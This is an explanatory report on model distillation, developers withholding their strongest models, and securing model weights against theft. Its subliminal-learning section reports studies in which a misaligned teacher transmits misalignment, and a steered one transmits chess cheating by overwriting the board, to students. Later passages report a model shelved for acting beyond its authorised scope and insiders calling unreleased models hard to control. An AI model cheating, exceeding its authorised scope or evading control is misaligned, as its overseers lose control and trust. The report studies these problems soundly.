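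DeepSeek then had an intermediate version of R1 attempt a large set of problems several times each. It kept the correct attempts, except those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples. Another 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model. The final set had 804,745 samples, including 395,285 in maths and 211,129 in code. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each and totalled about 4.3 billion tokens, equal to 0.03% of the amount Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

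The students were existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the samples without using reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. It includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
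|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student has less than 5% of R1's parameters but scores 91% as high as R1 in maths and 87% as high in science and programming. It reduces memory use more than computation, because R1 uses only some of its parameters for each token, while the student uses all of them.

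DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher. It gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science. That model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student of the same size, and it scored lower on every other test. The large model developed methods that the small one could copy but did not develop by itself, at least with that amount of training. This result supports building a large teacher more strongly than anything in the scaling-law study does, although DeepSeek notes that reinforcement learning after distillation would probably have improved the students further.

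Science and programming ability carried over poorly to the smallest student, which solves three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scores far below it in those two areas. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, guessing alone scores 25%, and the student's 33.8% is less than a fifth of the way from there to the teacher's score. A small model apparently learns a way of working through maths problems more easily than a large body of facts. The training set may also be partly responsible, because it had about forty maths samples for every one in the general science category.

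### Do distilled models fall behind?

In May 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told Semafor that distillation is a shortcut that often leads to a dead end. "You've basically stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge," he said. The columnist wrote that distilled models can be effective for specific tasks but will eventually fall behind on a wide range of general ones. The reasoning is that frontier developers don't publish their training data, so nobody who distills their models can know what those developers prioritised. Suleyman had a commercial interest in the comparison, because he was arguing against cheap Chinese models and said Microsoft was building its own models with "zero distillation".

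DeepSeek tested the students only on maths, science and code, so its results can't settle this. Within those subjects, his claim fits the very small students, which did much better at maths than at anything else. It is a poor fit for the students with 14 billion parameters or more, which were fairly close to R1 on everything in the table.

The scaling-law study used a more general measure, since predicting web text draws on all kinds of knowledge. Its students eventually lost their advantage over ordinary training, but only when an ordinary model of the same size had enough text and compute to catch up. This only partly resembles Suleyman's dead end, because the distilled model was the better general predictor until then.

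Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, offer indirect evidence from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, so a company that lacks computing power is unlikely to reach the frontier by distillation. Among smaller models, each developer's own techniques mattered much more. The compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50 among major developers. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among these techniques, along with better data and engineering, but can't separate their effects. Microsoft had the largest estimated advantage over small developers, about sixtyfold, while DeepSeek's was only 2.3-fold.

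The measurements support a narrower claim than Suleyman's, that a distilled model is unlikely to get far ahead of its teacher and loses breadth as it gets smaller. They don't show that distillation itself makes a model worse at general tasks than other models of its size and cost. His point about unknown training data also applies mainly to outsiders, because a company that distills its own withheld model knows what the teacher was trained on. It can also write new prompts for areas where the student is weak.

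### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn things that its training examples don't appear to contain. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used for distillation. After they corrected the student's strong bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had carried information about what a 3 looks like.

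In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preference from lists of numbers. They instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the fresh copy answered "owl" 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a copy without the instruction had no such effect.

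Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. In the later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. It endorsed violence and other things its developers would not want. The teacher solved school maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless. A student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of teachers that were not misaligned.

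The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass a preference to a Qwen model, nor did numbers from a Qwen model reliably pass one to GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly said that they share a starting point.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the condition. In a simplified version, both models begin with identical weights, and training shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative. The student therefore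 moves partly in the direction the teacher moved, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the text is about. If the models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the argument fails.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation in which the teacher acts much like a random network, turning a trait into meaningless shifts in its output. Only a student with nearly the same internal structure can turn those shifts back into the trait. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect.

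The theorem covers one small training step and doesn't show how large the effect will be in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left them out. Nief and colleagues could not check the OpenAI models in the same way because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

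More complex traits can pass through too, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls*. They steered a teacher to cheat at chess, for instance by overwriting the board position. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal signals while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. They then fine-tuned a student on the steered teacher's number lists. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, a skill no model could have picked up from its earlier training. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text learned nothing useful about the task except the answer format. When the student instead learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, its predictions explained 38%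 of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. So the developer's own method, matching probabilities, may also pass on more of what the developer doesn't want. But Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for every student, so their results don't answer the objection that full training removes the effect.

A small student usually can't share its teacher's starting weights, because it has fewer of them. Distilling a very large withheld model into a small commercial one should therefore carry less of this risk than training a new version of a model on its predecessor's output. Pruning might be an exception, since the student then begins with some of the teacher's weights. Repeated distillation might be another. In experiments with small image networks, Cloud and colleagues found that a student could also pick up the hidden signal if it had first learned to imitate the teacher's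 starting model. A company could create similar conditions if it distills a large model into a small one, fine-tunes the large one and then distills it into the small one again.

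## How often developers withhold their strongest models

Meta has given the clearest account of a withheld teacher model. In April 2025, it released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and described a third, Behemoth, which it was still training. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total, while Maverick had 17 billion active and 400 billion in total. Meta said it had trained Maverick partly to match Behemoth's probabilities.

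Distilling Maverick from Behemoth made economic sense. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and Behemoth has 288 billion. By the break-even formula for distillation, a student and teacher of those sizes save as much compute as distillation used once the student has served about 1.25 times as many tokens as the teacher scored. Meta lowered this break-even point by distilling while Behemoth was still in training. Behemoth already had to compute probabilities for its own training text, and Meta reused them as targets for most of Maverick's data. If all the scoring had required no extra compute, Maverick would have broken even after serving about a fifth as many tokens as it trained on.

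Meta had also planned to release Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that the company had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly beat rivals' best models on benchmarks. The teacher model Meta withheld was therefore very large but probably not one of the strongest models of its time.

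### Other early cases

Google's technical reports describe training smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, a practice called distillation. Google distilled the first Gemini generation's Nano models from larger Gemini models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Gemini 2.5 report says that models of Flash size and below learn from a teacher model's probabilities. Distillation is evidently routine at Google, but this doesn't show how often Google withholds its strongest models, because a company can also sell the teacher, as Google did with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

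The case of Claude 3.5 Opus is disputed. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it would release the model later that year, but didn't. In December the analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data and judge outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SemiAnalysis thought this made more economic sense than selling Opus, since customers would get a better Sonnet at about the same running cost.

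Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had not used a larger or more expensive model in any way to train 3.5 Sonnet. His statement contradicts Erdil's guess that Sonnet had learned from a larger model. It may not fully answer SemiAnalysis's claim, because Anthropic released two versions of 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. Amodei wrote that the training took place nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the June version better. Anthropic could have used Opus to improve only the October version, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

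OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 to developers for four and a half months, from February to July 2025, at $150 per million output tokens, fifteen times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI called the model very large and compute-intensive, and said at launch that it was unsure whether to keep serving it to developers. Some ChatGPT subscribers kept access after July.

GPT-4.5 was expensive and faced strong competition from smaller models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a common nickname for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

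Epoch AI attributes this to new methods of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. These methods produced the reasoning models, which could match older models with roughly a tenth of the initial training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of two equally good models that each cost $2 million in post-training, one after $200 million of initial training and the other after $20 million. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments than OpenAI could manage. GPT-4.5 was therefore OpenAI's largest model but no longer its strongest, and its withdrawal is weak evidence about whether OpenAI was keeping its best work internal.

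Limited computing power also makes it unlikely that developers were hiding far larger models in 2025. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. If GPT-5 had continued the growth of earlier generations, its training run would have used around half of them for three months, when the company needed them for customers and experiments. You did not expect a training run of that size before 2027. A developer could still have had a stronger unreleased model of ordinary size.

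### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to a small group of partner companies. *Модель, яка "лякає"* (2026), a translation of a Bloomberg article on the Ukrainian site iPress, reports that Anthropic limited access so that companies could find their own flaws before attackers did. In tests, Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser when told to. The article and Stratechery both mention scarce chips and distillation by rivals as other possible reasons.

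It also quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, who wrote that the best models might no longer be public in the way people were used to, because of limited compute, economics, competitive advantage and safety. At the time, outsiders knew about Mythos mostly from Anthropic and a few early users, so they could hardly judge how far ahead of the public models it was.

The public soon got models of the same class as Mythos Preview. Nine weeks after announcing it, Anthropic published a system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) on 9 June for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version for ordinary customers. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The export-control order of June 2026 may also have affected who could use the newest models that summer, so Anthropic may not have chosen every limit on access.

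By November, the two names referred to the same underlying model. According to TecAdmin, Mythos 5.2 is Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. It has the same price, but buyers must pass Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity or life sciences, or use it through a security product for large companies. Anthropic had gone from restricting access to the model itself in April to restricting a version with fewer safeguards, while offering the same underlying model to the public.

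OpenAI and Google have also released models to outsiders in stages. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced general availability on 9 July after a limited preview in which OpenAI had planned to keep testing the models with partners. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access on 30 September, and TecAdmin dates its release to 13 October. Gemini 4 Carbon went to cyber defenders in late October and to everyone on 10 November. In each case the restricted period was short, and the developer then sold the model.

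### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, OpenAI wrote in a document published on 18 November that it had delayed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria.

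OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before, 50 days after the first report that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for good, or it may have repaired the model and sold it under the new number. OpenAI would have to disclose how much the two models share for outsiders to know which.

Customers could still buy smaller models from the same generation. TecAdmin mentions two that OpenAI sold, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Nothing public establishes that either learned from GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI appeared to be selling students without their teacher. Customers could also still use GPT-6 Astra. A safety problem in a family's largest model can leave the same models on sale as a deliberate plan to keep the teacher internal.

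### The unreleased models of November 2026

The people who spoke to Mills claimed that a new model was on its way and that the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more powerful than anything on sale. They described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and said that the models were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the control problem could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, which would go well beyond reserving them for internal use.

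Mathematics provides evidence that outsiders can check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with an unreleased research version of Claude and presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. According to Exame, the communities around Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and Mathlib, its mathematics library, said they had formally verified the result. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

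A verified proof is good evidence of what a model and the people working with it can do, because its correctness doesn't depend on anyone's account of the model. It is weaker evidence of a gap between internal and public models. To measure the gap, someone would have to give a public model the same problems, computing power and expert help. A long run on many chips can also produce better results than a model gives with the computing power a customer would ordinarily pay for, so part of the difference could come from the extra computation rather than the weights.

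The claim about internal-only use has less support. Exame notes that neither company has announced that it will keep its next generation internal or stop training. Its article relies on Mills for what employees said, so it doesn't independently confirm her reporting, but it does compare that reporting with the release record. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on sale on 17 November. On 23 November, the day before Mills's article appeared, it began offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT.

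These were major models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the company's new frontier model. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, advertised it as available for $20 a month, in a quote included in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog, thezvi. Anthropic had put its top public model, Fable 5.2, on general sale eight days earlier. Mowshowitz found that the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

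OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and sells it with safeguards that block some requests. So a dangerous capability has not been enough to make the company withhold a model. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour, and Mills's sources also worried about control. If models become harder to control as they become more capable, the November releases are a poor guide to what the companies will do with stronger models.

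OpenAI's wording is compatible with a stronger internal model. In the system card, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is deploying *externally* at the High level for AI self-improvement, which means the model can contribute substantially to AI research. An internal model could have reached that level earlier, though OpenAI may have written "externally" only to be careful.

### What OpenAI's own measurements show

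On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of the company's released and internal models in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The essay uses them to argue for shared limits on AI development. It also provides the best evidence from a developer that its next model is ahead of the one it sells.

The measure is log-perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The tester does the same for each token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

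log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln p_i

Here n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.03. This average is the loss in the distillation scaling laws. Lower is better, and a perfect score is zero.

Pachocki reports log-perplexity on code from OpenAI's internal codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability that a model would have to assign to every correct token to get that score.

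| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model behind the mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range in which Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Microsoft published its own figure after the essay appeared. It used the same test set, with OpenAI's permission, and its model splits text into tokens the same way. Mustafa Suleyman said the result put MAI-2 in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the model before post-training.

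The essay plots GPT-6.2 Astra and the next internal model on its chart but gives no figure for either in the text. Mowshowitz describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the internal model. If GPT-6.2's base model is better than GPT-5.6's, it scores below about 0.82, and Pachocki describes the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as one OpenAI has yet to enter. That would make the gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model less than 0.12. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, so even a much smaller gap could matter a great deal.

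The chart shows that OpenAI has trained a base model that predicts the company's code better than the one behind its best product, but not how much more the new model can do for a user. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about and that it leaves out reasoning, which greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while OpenAI's products improved enormously.

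Perplexity can be a misleading measure of how strong a withheld model is. GPT-4.5's log-perplexity was close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out much later. For months after OpenAI stopped selling GPT-4.5 to developers, the company had a better base model than the ones behind its products. By perplexity alone, GPT-4.5 would count as a strong withheld model, but GPT-5 was more useful for coding and search. The next internal model may also need a lot of post-training before it is better than GPT-6.2 Astra at anything customers want.

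Small differences in perplexity can also accompany large differences in ability. Some of the code is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. Pachocki expects gains to look smaller as models approach it, even if each one brings a larger jump in capability. OpenAI's models began to produce important mathematical results once the company upgraded to the model that scored about 0.76, and he says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. But OpenAI was also improving its training methods and its use of reasoning over the same period, so the timing doesn't establish that better prediction caused those results.

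The results also depend on the choice of test text. Raschka notes that developers must choose how much code to train on, and a model trained on more code could do better on this test without being better at other things. Pachocki similarly says that the ability of the company's oldest models to predict code is a poor guide to their general ability because of what they were trained on. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

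OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new method needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's score would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. This change could explain some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4, but it is less likely to explain the gap between GPT-6.2 and its successor, unless OpenAI has changed its method again.

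The chart can't show whether OpenAI will withhold the internal model, either. It plots models by release date or evaluation date, so the horizontal distance between two points is not a release lag. Even a developer that sells every model it makes would have a better one in progress for most of the year.

### How long models stay internal before release

Recent system cards rarely give the date of a model's first internal use, which would make release lags easy to calculate. The clearest figure is still the six-month lag that Stix and colleagues reported for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes blocking tests before internal use, then a restricted period, then wider availability to staff as a coding agent, but gives no dates. According to Mowshowitz, the card for GPT-6.2 Astra confirms that OpenAI used the model internally but also gives no date.

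Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused internal Astra work that didn't meet its new controls. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first outside customers on 3 September, 27 days later. If the paused work included ordinary use by staff as well as training and testing, the release lag was at least 27 days.

The time between a model's knowledge cutoff (the date of the latest material in its main training data) and its release is an approximate upper limit on how long the developer withheld the finished model, because training can't finish before the cutoff. TecAdmin lists a cutoff of 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 183 days before its release. Fable 5.2 has a June cutoff, at most 161 days before its release. The actual delays were almost certainly much shorter, since training and testing took up part of that time. Staff may have used earlier versions before the final models were ready.

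Even a short lag between finishing a model and releasing it matters when new models arrive this often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. With a 27-day lag, the public would be without the company's best finished model for 36% of that time. Anthropic's last two Fable releases came after gaps of 84 and 69 days, so a lag of eleven weeks (77 days) would keep its customers behind its staff almost all the time.

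### The recorded cases

The table sorts the cases by what is known about each. Models that may or may not go on sale later appear separately.

| Developer and model | What the developer served instead | Duration | Source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Withheld teacher** | | | |
| Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth | Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, with open weights | Announced April 2025, never released | Developer's announcement |
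| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Opus (disputed) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Expected in 2024, never released | Outside analysts; the chief executive denied that a larger model helped train Sonnet |
| **Release lag** | | | |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 6 months | Stix and colleagues |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably at least 27 days | Developer's statements and press reports |
| **Unreleased, future unknown** | | | |
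| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra and smaller GPT-6.1 models | 50 days from the first report to GPT-6.2 Astra | Press report, later the developer's document |
| OpenAI, the model behind the 722 manuscripts | GPT-6 Astra | Unreleased when the manuscripts appeared | Developer's announcement |
| OpenAI, the next model on the perplexity chart | GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | Developer's measurements |
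| Anthropic, "Model 2" | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Unknown | Developer's risk report, through Gizchina |
| Anthropic, the research version of Claude | Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown | Press reports and a verified proof |
| **Restricted release** | | | |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus models | About 9 weeks until the Fable 5 system card | Developer's announcement |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Earlier Gemini models | 13 days | Press reports |
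| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | About 2 weeks | TecAdmin, from the developer's pages |
| **Full product family** | | | |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | Nothing: it was on sale beside GPT-4o | Sold to developers for 4½ months | Developer's announcements |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Nothing: it was on sale beside its student, Flash | Sold from 2024 | Developer's technical report |

Some rows may describe the same model, so the five unreleased entries may describe as few as two models. The model behind OpenAI's manuscripts could be related to GPT-6.1 Astra or to the next model on the chart, and Anthropic's "Model 2" could be an earlier version of Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 or the research version of Claude.

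### How common each arrangement is

Few permanently withheld teacher models are publicly documented. Behemoth is the only one that its own developer has described, and it was too weak to be a good example of a company keeping its strongest weights internal. Claude 3.5 Opus would be a better example if SemiAnalysis was right. The unreleased models of 2026 could become more examples, but outsiders don't know whether the companies use them to train the models they sell.

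Release lags are nearly universal, because developers have to test a model before selling it, and their own staff do the testing and improvement. How much useful work staff do with the model during that time varies more. Recent lags seem to last from weeks to a few months, but too few dates are available to calculate a proper average.

Restricted release became common in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave selected outsiders early access to a leading model at least once between April and November, usually for a few weeks or less. Restrictions on versions with fewer safeguards last longer, but they don't keep the model's weights internal, because the public uses the same underlying model.

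Developers still normally sell their full range of finished products. In November 2026, each of the three companies sold its top public model alongside cheaper ones. This arrangement has the strongest evidence because anyone can look up the price lists, but those lists don't show whether a company has a better model that it doesn't sell.

The count of withheld models is probably too low because developers keep some of them secret. Announcing a restricted model such as Mythos attracts partners and shows caution, but a developer has much less reason to disclose an effective teacher model that rivals would like to know about. Behemoth is on the list because Meta announced it before finishing it. If Meta had said nothing until it had fully tested the model, outsiders might have known only that Maverick was distilled from a larger model.

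Leaks can distort the count in the other direction, because they describe a company at one moment. Suppose two companies each finish a new model every 75 days, use it internally for 60 days and then sell it. On any given day, each has an 80% chance of holding a stronger unreleased model. If their schedules are independent, both do on 64% of days, although neither withholds any model permanently. Mills's report that both companies had stronger unreleased models would therefore be unsurprising under ordinary release lags. Her report stands out for calling the models "far more powerful" and for describing a debate about never releasing such models, but the evidence for both is mostly the word of unnamed employees.

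## How limiting copies protects weights from theft

A developer that sells a model needs enough replicas to meet peak demand, and each replica holds the full weights. Erdil's estimates for Llama 3.1 405B imply that one replica on eight GPUs produces about 3,400 tokens per second. A service that produces 100 billion tokens a day would need about 340 replicas, even if demand never varied. With Llama 3 70B it would need about 80, because each replica handles more traffic. Selling a smaller model therefore reduces both the cost and the number of copies on public servers.

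### Who can reach a served copy

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) compares how exposed weights are during training and serving. During training, the weights change constantly and stay in a few tightly managed clusters. During serving, the finished weights sit in GPU memory for long periods, often in data centres owned by cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The developer controls the software on the machines it rents, but not the building, the connections between the chips or the other customers on the same network.

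Each new host also brings its own administrators, suppliers and management software. Jain and colleagues describe three kinds of outsider who might read weights without breaking into the developer's software: other tenants of the same cloud, tenants whose GPUs share the same high-speed connections, and people with physical access to the hardware.

Confidential computing offers some protection by using chip features to stop the cloud company's software from reading what a customer's machine is processing. Jain and colleagues write that it causes a slowdown of 10% to 20% and that most inference runs without it. Even with it, the weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Jain and colleagues have a reason to stress the gaps in existing defences because they are promoting their own, but RAND's experts also considered the technology immature in 2024.

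Withholding a model lets its developer keep the weights at one or two well-guarded sites instead of wherever it can find enough GPUs for its customers. The developer might still rent the hardware, so withholding doesn't guarantee private machines.

### How the risk grows with the number of sites

Suppose that n sites hold the weights and that each has a probability q of leaking them in a given year. If the sites are independent, they all stay secure with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one theft is:

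risk = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Nobody knows the true value of q. The table shows the yearly risk for three assumed values.

| Risk at each site | 5 sites | 200 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 5% | 87% |

If each site had a 0.1% chance of theft per year, a company with five sites would have a 2.5% chance of at least one theft over five years, and a company with 200 sites would have a 63% chance. A site here means a place with its own guards, administrators and network connections, so a hundred copies of the weights in one hall may count as one site.

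Having fewer sites can also make each one safer. RAND calls it critical to centralise copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on doing so. If a developer with five sites can watch each one closely enough to halve q, its yearly risk falls from 0.5% to 0.25%.

A forgotten copy can undo the protection gained by limiting copies. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate route for thieves, and gives the example of a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose stolen laptop held copied records on 17.5 million people. Researchers might similarly leave old training files on a server that the security team doesn't know about. One such copy with a 5% yearly risk of theft adds as much risk as 51 sites at 0.1% each.

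### When one break-in opens every site

Sites are rarely independent, because a developer usually runs the same software at all of them and lets the same administrators manage them. Let c be the yearly probability of a shared failure that exposes every site at once. The formula becomes:

risk = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^n

With q still at 0.1%, the benefit of having fewer sites shrinks quickly as c rises:

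| Risk of a shared failure | 5 sites | 200 sites | Reduction from closing 195 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 18% | 36-fold |
| 2% | 2.5% | 20% | 8-fold |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 2.5-fold |

RAND collected many real examples of this kind of attack. Hackers who broke into a poorly protected test server at the Sands casino company found a senior engineer's credentials there and used them to compromise the rest of the network. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders forged Microsoft login tokens, which gave them access to the affected organisations' cloud resources.

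Shared software carries a similar danger, because one flaw in a program that runs at every site could let a thief into whichever site is easiest to reach. The flaw may be a zero-day, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. An earlier RAND study found that a typical zero-day stayed secret for five years after an attacker discovered it. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview may make such flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find.

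Confining the teacher model to a few sites protects its weights from theft much less if those sites share administrator accounts and management software with the public service. An intruder could break into a machine that serves the student model and use what they find there to reach the teacher.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is the most detailed public guide to preventing weight theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They also searched the literature for attacks that had worked on other digital systems. RAND included an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public.

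RAND identified 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights, in nine categories. The number of sites holding the weights directly affects some of them, such as physical break-ins and access by cloud suppliers. It matters less for stolen passwords and bribery, which depend more on how many people have access. The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and RAND warns that they may be too low because states keep many successful attacks secret.

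Each of the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes the protection needed against one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Main rules for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Encrypt the weights and log access; ordinary cloud data centres are acceptable |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Keep the weights on servers, never on laptops, and prevent or search for stray copies |
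| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use a few centrally managed locations and machines that no other organisation shares |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolate the machines physically and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cut the network off completely, or use special hardware that cannot output the weights |

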